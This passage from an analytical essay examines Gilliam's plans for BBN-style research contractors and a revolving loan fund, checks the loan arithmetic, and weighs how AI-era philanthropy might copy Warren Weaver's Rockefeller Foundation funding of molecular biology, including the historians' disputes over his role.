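Gilliam's stake in BBNs also ties him to ARIA, which pays for a program at his employer, Renaissance Philanthropy, that helps to found BBNs under the name "frontier research contractors". According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *UK Horizons*, the program aims to support four groups a year with up to £100,000 each, and Gilliam runs it and meets the founders every week. Renaissance Philanthropy introduced the first founders in December 2025. Six weeks later, Gilliam published the ARIA ranking in his $10 million appeal for the BBN Fund.

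### The BBN Fund and its loans

According to that appeal, the fund would support new BBNs in three ways. It would offer low- or no-interest loans without collateral, for example to a group that has won a contract but must pay salaries before the first payment arrives. It would invest in return for a share of a group's revenue, perhaps with no payments for the first 18 months and none after eight years. It would also give undirected grants, typically about 20% of a BBN's budget, for research that no customer had ordered.

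The loans are supposed to make the money go further. Gilliam writes that if about 80% of each loan comes back within 18 months, the fund could create about five times as many BBNs as it could by giving the same money away in undirected grants. Suppose the fund starts with $1 million. It lends all of it, gets $800,000 back and lends that, then gets $640,000 back and lends that too. The total after *n* rounds, in millions of dollars, is

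1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / (1 − 0.8)

Three rounds give $2.44 million, and the third loan goes out three years after the first. Ten rounds give $4.46 million, but the tenth loan goes out after 13 and a half years. The total approaches $5 million only as the number of rounds grows without limit. A donor who wants results within five years should expect a multiple of about three.

The result also depends heavily on the repayment rate. At 50%, the limit falls to $2 million. Gilliam has no record of such loans to support the 80% rate, and he lists the average repayment as one of the questions the fund would answer. His reason for optimism is that many borrowers would already have contracts in prospect. But the comparison with grants also assumes that a loan helps a founder as much as a grant of the same size, even though the founder has to repay the loan.

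Gilliam and Tam do not seem to have raised the money, though they could have private commitments. In May 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funds* listed a dozen programs, none of them the BBN Fund, and there appears to have been no announcement since. Gilliam had also promised a guest post about BBNs every Friday for two months, including one by Tam on why investors might want to fund them. By May, FreakTakes had published only one of these posts, on crop genetics.

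### Can a lab live on contracts without losing its goal?

A group that needs to cover next month's salaries may take whatever work it can get. Gilliam recognizes this danger and considers a BBN a failure if it becomes a shortsighted contractor, even if it makes money. He names Raytheon, which bought the original BBN in 2009, as an example of what a BBN should not become.

Gilliam says the group should accept only customers whose problems lie on the way to its own goal, as the hospital system did for Licklider's team. Someone with a strong technical vision has to choose the contracts, and undirected money pays for the research that customers won't fund. He also argues that the original BBN had a natural safeguard, because it could not have recruited such good people if the work had become dull.

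BBN's experience with the ARPAnet suggests that this safeguard had limits. As more people came to depend on the network, BBN put reliability ahead of experiments that might interrupt the service. Gilliam suspects this disappointed some of its researchers. He rightly treats the change as a symptom of success, but successful contracts, like bad ones, can displace a lab's research.

Nobody knows how much undirected money is enough. Gilliam thinks that leaving about 20% of the budget undirected could make many BBNs roughly twice as ambitious. In *Wanted*, a guest post that Gilliam helped to shape, Alex Obadia (2025) makes the same claim for about 30%. Obadia is a program manager at ARIA and knows the problem from the customer's side. Neither man explains how he would measure ambition.

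### AI labs and the Topos Institute

In a footnote to the fund's plan, Gilliam names AI labs, hedge funds, and philanthropies run by technology founders among the new customers that can buy research as flexibly as the early ARPA did. He doesn't name a BBN that has a contract with any of them. One inference from his argument is that an AI lab that wants measurements to train or test a scientific model would be a natural customer for a BBN that builds instruments.

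He also hopes BBNs could be a way to fund more groups like the early DeepMind without investors who expect a sale. But DeepMind would probably have struggled to find a customer for software that played Atari games, and a contract for a commercial product might have taken it in another direction. The BBN model seems better suited to AI work that solves somebody's problem along the way, as CMU's did for DARPA.

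The Topos Institute in Berkeley, California, is Gilliam's clearest current example. It works on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the relationships between them. Quanta Magazine's *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place* (2026) illustrates its use with an epidemic model. Ordinary software may store "35" without recording whether it means people, dollars or doses of a drug, which makes mistakes more likely. Topos builds tools that record these meanings so that experts from different fields can combine their models.

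In February 2025 Topos was working on ARIA's Safeguarded AI program. Its chief executive, Brendan Fong, gave Gilliam the example of an AI system that helps run Britain's power grid, where a mistake could cause deaths. Topos aimed to help engineers and other experts write down a precise model of the grid and the limits the AI must stay within. They would then test the AI's proposals inside the model and look for something close to a mathematical guarantee of safety before anyone used them.

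The interview, FreakTakes' *A Category Theory-Inspired BBN*, also contains some of the best evidence on whether contracts distract a lab. Fong estimated that at least half of the money from Topos's early DARPA contracts paid for work it would have wanted to do anyway, and he hoped to raise that share to nearly 100%. About a third of the institute's funding up to then had been undirected, well above Gilliam's 20%, and Fong called this money critical to getting started. Yet when Gilliam asked what he would do with an FRO's budget, Fong said he would like about $10 million but would keep seeking contracts, because customers' problems kept the research grounded.

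## Who should pay for AI-driven science, and who should decide?

The labs and contractors that Gilliam favors need money years before they have results. In May 2026 he suggested a new source, the donors and foundations that AI companies are making rich. Nan Ransohoff had just estimated how much they might give away in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion at the time. Anthropic's seven founders had pledged 80% of their wealth, or about $90 billion, and Ransohoff put the employees' charitable funds at $60 billion. If donors spent 10% of this $370 billion each year, they would add $37 billion to the roughly $600 billion that Americans already give. Her upper figure of about $100 billion assumes that the companies double in value and donors spend 15%.

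The spending rate is the least certain part of the estimate. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that rich people gave only about 1% or 1.5% a year in two earlier waves of new wealth. At 1.5%, $370 billion would yield about $5.6 billion a year. That rate is probably too low for the OpenAI Foundation, whose shares already belong to a charity. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* assumes the foundation would have to pay out 5% a year, or $11 billion. Much of the rest depended on stock market listings that the two companies were still planning in September, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

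The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel included a question about the OpenAI Foundation's money in his essay contest. Gilliam answers in *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* that the foundation should look for people like Warren Weaver, give each a very young field and plenty of money, and be patient for a decade or two.

### What Weaver did

Max Mason, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, recruited his former student Weaver, who was then a mathematics professor at Wisconsin. Weaver took the job partly because he thought he lacked the "creative spark" of a good researcher, according to *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987). His division had roughly $2 million a year, a little under $50 million in today's money. He wanted biologists to use the tools and methods of physics and chemistry, at a time when, Gilliam writes, they had little besides the optical microscope.

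Before Weaver, the division had taken applications from scientists in broad areas and funded the best until the money ran out. Weaver chose the field first and then looked for the best people in it. By Gilliam's count, the division spent about 80% of its budget on what Weaver later named molecular biology, for some two decades before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. Many key experiments failed or barely worked in the first five years. In 1948 the physicist Leo Szilard was still wondering whether the field was too young to join.

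Weaver used the remaining 20% to explore possible next fields. He also relied on field strategists, people who build up a field by recruiting researchers, matching them with funders and removing obstacles. Gilliam's main examples are Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria, who talked young scientists into molecular biology one at a time.

Gilliam argues for concentrating grants in one field because they make each other more valuable. A new instrument is more useful if there are already chemists trained to use it, and those chemists are more useful if biologists bring them good questions. Spreading the same grants over ten fields loses most of this benefit. Gilliam thinks so few funders copy Weaver because they lack courage and trust. Most people who tried Weaver's approach at a large foundation today would lose patience, get scared or get fired.

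### Was the bet as bold as it looks?

The historian Robert Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, worked through the foundation's archives in the 1970s and found that Weaver had originally planned a broader program. His first detailed proposal, in the autumn of 1932, included psychology, the earth and the atmosphere, the structure of matter and the theory of probability. Mason removed most of this, and the trustees ended the earth science program in 1934, after the Depression had cut the foundation's income. Kohler thinks the cuts helped Weaver by removing distractions.

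The field was also older than Gilliam suggests. Kohler sees "nothing novel" in the idea of reforming biology with physics and chemistry, which many biologists were already promoting. By the late 1930s Weaver favored biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which had laboratories, recruits and a record of success. Biophysics had few secure jobs and no real departments, and the foundation was unwilling to build them. Weaver instead recommended biophysics to another foundation, as a field for donors with faith and patience.

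Weaver spread his money widely within the theme. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics and the rest in areas from genetics to nutrition. A typical grant was about $6,700 a year for three years. With so many projects, he didn't depend on any single one succeeding. Kohler also judges that new physical techniques were almost certain to produce something striking when scientists applied them to old biological problems.

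Accounts of the early results also differ. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes progress in the 1930s as extremely fast, though it is telling its own founders' story. Weaver wrote in 1936 that the program's major success was still more potential than actual. He probably had plenty of ordinary results to show his trustees, while the deeper change in biology took much longer. If so, his patience is easier for other funders to copy, because a program officer can wait longer for a major change in a field if the program keeps producing useful papers.

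### Fifteen of eighteen laureates

Gilliam's most persuasive statistic is that the foundation had supported 15 of the 18 people who won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology by 1965. According to Rees, the count came from the geneticist George Beadle in the late 1960s, and Weaver passed it on. Beadle was not a neutral judge of who belonged on the list, because Weaver's division had helped pay for the work that won him the prize in 1958.

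Whether backing 15 of the 18 winners is impressive depends on what share of the field's serious researchers the foundation supported. If it supported 80% of them, it would have backed about 14 winners by picking names at random. If it supported only 30%, random choice would have given it about five, and 15 would be very impressive. Neither Gilliam nor Rees gives this share, but it may have been high, since Rees writes that the division's budget was a large part of all the money available for research in the United States in 1932.

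Rockefeller money reached many laureates who had nothing to do with Weaver's plan. In *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline*, Breidenbach lists 47 who had significant support from Rockefeller institutions before their prizes. Some of them worked at Rockefeller's own medical institute, and some merely sat on its board. The list also leaves out Beadle, which shows how much such counts depend on the counter's judgment about whom to include.

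The timing is better evidence, because the 15 winners first received help an average of more than 19 years before the prize, so Weaver was not just backing people who were already famous. Delbrück also wrote to Weaver in 1967 that without the foundation's support he would "hardly have been able" to make his contributions. Max Perutz, who later worked out the structure of hemoglobin, had run out of money after Hitler invaded Austria, and a Rockefeller grant kept him in research from 1939 to 1945. The grants clearly changed some careers, but we can't tell from these cases what would have happened to the field without the grants.

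Historians have argued about this. In 1982 Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard view that Weaver's program was central to the rise of molecular biology. According to García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), she argued that the foundation sped up the study of life at the molecular level by paying to move techniques from physics and chemistry into biology. But she held that the discipline itself emerged only in the 1960s, and owed more to the new relationship between science and government after the war. Four historians published replies.

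The two sides disagree partly about what it means to create a field. Weaver did a lot if it means getting physicists and chemists to work on biological problems, and Kohler credits him with changing the direction of biochemistry by funding outsiders over the discipline's older leaders. His part was smaller if creating a field means establishing departments, journals and a shared identity. Gilliam's claim that Weaver "funded molecular biology into existence" is too strong by either definition. Weaver's role in the Green Revolution can also be overstated, since Norman Borlaug began his wheat research in Mexico in 1944, in a program the Rockefeller Foundation supported, years before Weaver moved much of his budget into agriculture.

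### How many fields can AI donors afford?

Gilliam writes that AI's philanthropists can pay for several Weavers at once, but can't "diversify their way to Weaver", meaning they can't find the next molecular biology by spreading grants over many fields. Whether he is right depends on how much a field's chances fall when it gets less money. Suppose a field that receives the whole budget has a 20% chance of a great success. If a field that receives a tenth of the budget has a 1% chance, ten such fields have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, and the donor should concentrate. If it has a 5% chance, the ten fields together have about a 40% chance, and the donor should diversify. Gilliam's argument requires the steeper fall, which one success story can't establish.

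He softened the claim in a footnote after reading Ransohoff. He had been imagining gifts of about $5 billion a year, but now thought even $1 billion might be enough to diversify in cheaper subjects, such as computational law or applied history done with computers.

AI donors may be able to diversify more than Gilliam thought. $5 billion is about a hundred times Weaver's budget in today's money. But Weaver controlled a large share of American research money, while $5 billion is only about a tenth of the combined spending of the NIH and NSF. The share probably matters most in an established science, where a new donor competes with the government for people and laboratories. In a field that has no name yet, the kind Gilliam recommends, a donor with a few million dollars may be the largest funder.

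### Who stops a bad bet?

Gilliam thinks a foundation has to give single individuals authority, as companies do with executives, but with more freedom than executives usually get. This fits his preference for labs with one or two strong directors. He adds that Weaver studied his field closely enough to tell a useful failure from a dead end. He does not say who should step in if the person in charge can't make that distinction.

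In 1934 the Rockefeller Foundation trustee Raymond Fosdick led a review of all the foundation's programs, after privately warning Weaver about "bizarre" or "esoteric" projects. Simon Flexner, who directed Rockefeller's medical institute, thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to dominate research in biology, and said he would not have approved Weaver's program as a whole. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, expected important knowledge within a few decades but saw no evidence that spending heavily would bring quick answers. Fosdick kept the program going, but the trustees barred large projects and bigger budgets for the time being.

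Weaver needed some restraint, and the program that Gilliam admires is what remained after other people cut a good deal of what he proposed. He had presented it to the trustees as a "science of man" that might cure mental disorders by treating glands and help to "breed, in the future, superior men". In 1937 Fosdick moved the research on hormones, sex and nutrition to the medical division, and by then Weaver was rather relieved to lose it. Weaver could also be wrong about science. When he arrived in New York, he believed that quantum mechanics was a passing fad.

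But Weaver also needed protection. One trustee wanted to spend much of the foundation's money on studying crime, because he feared civilization might collapse before any research paid off. Kohler calls Fosdick's constant support for Weaver crucial. A modern Weaver would need someone in Fosdick's position with the authority to cut parts of the program and the patience to defend the rest.

Stopping a bet can also be a mistake. In 1949 Weaver circulated a memo proposing that computers translate languages, an idea he considered one of his few original and important ones. The foundation and the government paid for research on it. In the mid-1960s an official committee judged that machine translation would be unproductive for the foreseeable future and recommended that the government fund linguistics instead. Computers now translate very well. The committee may still have been right about the methods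 of the time, since the later ones needed far more text and computing power. But someone who judged Weaver's idea by its first 15 years would have called it a failure.

It is doubtful that the OpenAI Foundation could provide this kind of oversight. Critics told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it remains too closely tied to the company. They contrast it with the independently governed foundations that California created in the 1990s to receive the charitable assets of nonprofit health insurers that became businesses. Gilliam does not discuss the foundation's board, although his proposal would require the board to leave one person's program alone for many years, even when the company might want something else.

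Patel had asked how to make AI "go well", and Gilliam treated this as a question about how to spend the money. In his texts on AI and research, he gives no view on how governments should regulate AI, how developers should make it safe or how fast they should build it.

### What the money should buy

Gilliam wants new donors to fund three neglected areas: new fields, instruments and hands-on discovery. Weaver's record best supports the case for instruments. His division paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States, machines that separate large molecules by spinning them at great speed. It also paid for work with radioactive tracers and for X-ray studies of proteins. Abir-Am's argument that the foundation mainly moved techniques between sciences weakens the claim that Weaver created a discipline, but it supports funding instruments.

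AI may make this need more urgent. Suppose a biology project takes two years, one for planning and analysis and one for running experiments. If AI makes the planning and analysis ten times faster, the project still takes 1.1 years, and better AI reasoning alone could not bring it below one year. Speeding up the experiments would require better instruments, more instruments, or robots to run the experiments.

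OpenAI's AI-written manuscripts of October 2026 are consistent with this view, since a proof needs no new measurements. They are only indirect evidence, because OpenAI chose which problems to give its model, and they don't measure how much AI speeds up work in a biology laboratory. Gilliam offers no measurements of his own.

Gilliam's case for practical work is the least developed. Besides the lack of test fields for construction, he mentions a proposal by Edwin Land, cofounder of Polaroid, that MIT's business school run a "model company" where people could try new forms of industry. He considers this a good problem for a Weaver in the age of AI, but does not say what the company would make or how anyone would judge it.

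Gilliam expects consensus-minded NIH panels and venture capitalists to keep neglecting such work. A ten-year fund that had backed Weaver's future laureates would have closed long before most of them won their prizes. The NIH's methods come partly from Weaver, however, who helped develop the modest research grant for a single project. Physics Today describes the private foundations' way of choosing grants as a template for the public funders that followed. According to Kohler, individual managers had much less discretion at the federal agencies because of the agencies' size and their use of peer review. Gilliam wants donors to give managers that discretion again.

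He is more hopeful about the NSF's Tech Labs, a public program meant to support independent research teams outside the usual university grants. He thinks it may help BBNs. If it does, AI donors would have less reason to pay for BBNs and could spend more on fields that have no public funder.

### Do donors need new organizations?

Many people who work in charities object to the idea that AI money needs new institutions. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls it an "alarming misapprehension" that nonprofits lack the talent, speed and ambition to use so much money. The United States has 1.8 million nonprofits, and the writers see no need for technology donors to rebuild the sector in their own image while families struggle with rising costs and overstretched services.

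This objection applies more to Ransohoff, who argues that the country has far too few great organizations to absorb the money, than to Gilliam. Gilliam limits his advice to donors who want to fund research, and a job-training charity can't develop a new microscope. The critics would probably answer that this choice is the problem, since a donor who finds research exciting may never ask what people nearby need. Gilliam also shares some of the attitude they dislike. He names risk-taking with capital as one of Silicon Valley's advantages and assumes the skill will carry over from companies to science. Investors in companies find out fairly soon whether they were wrong, while Weaver had to wait two decades when he funded science.

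Yet Weaver gave most of his grants to scientists at existing universities such as Caltech, Copenhagen and Uppsala, which paid for the buildings and other overheads. A donor who copied him closely might have less need for new research organizations than Gilliam's work on BBNs implies.
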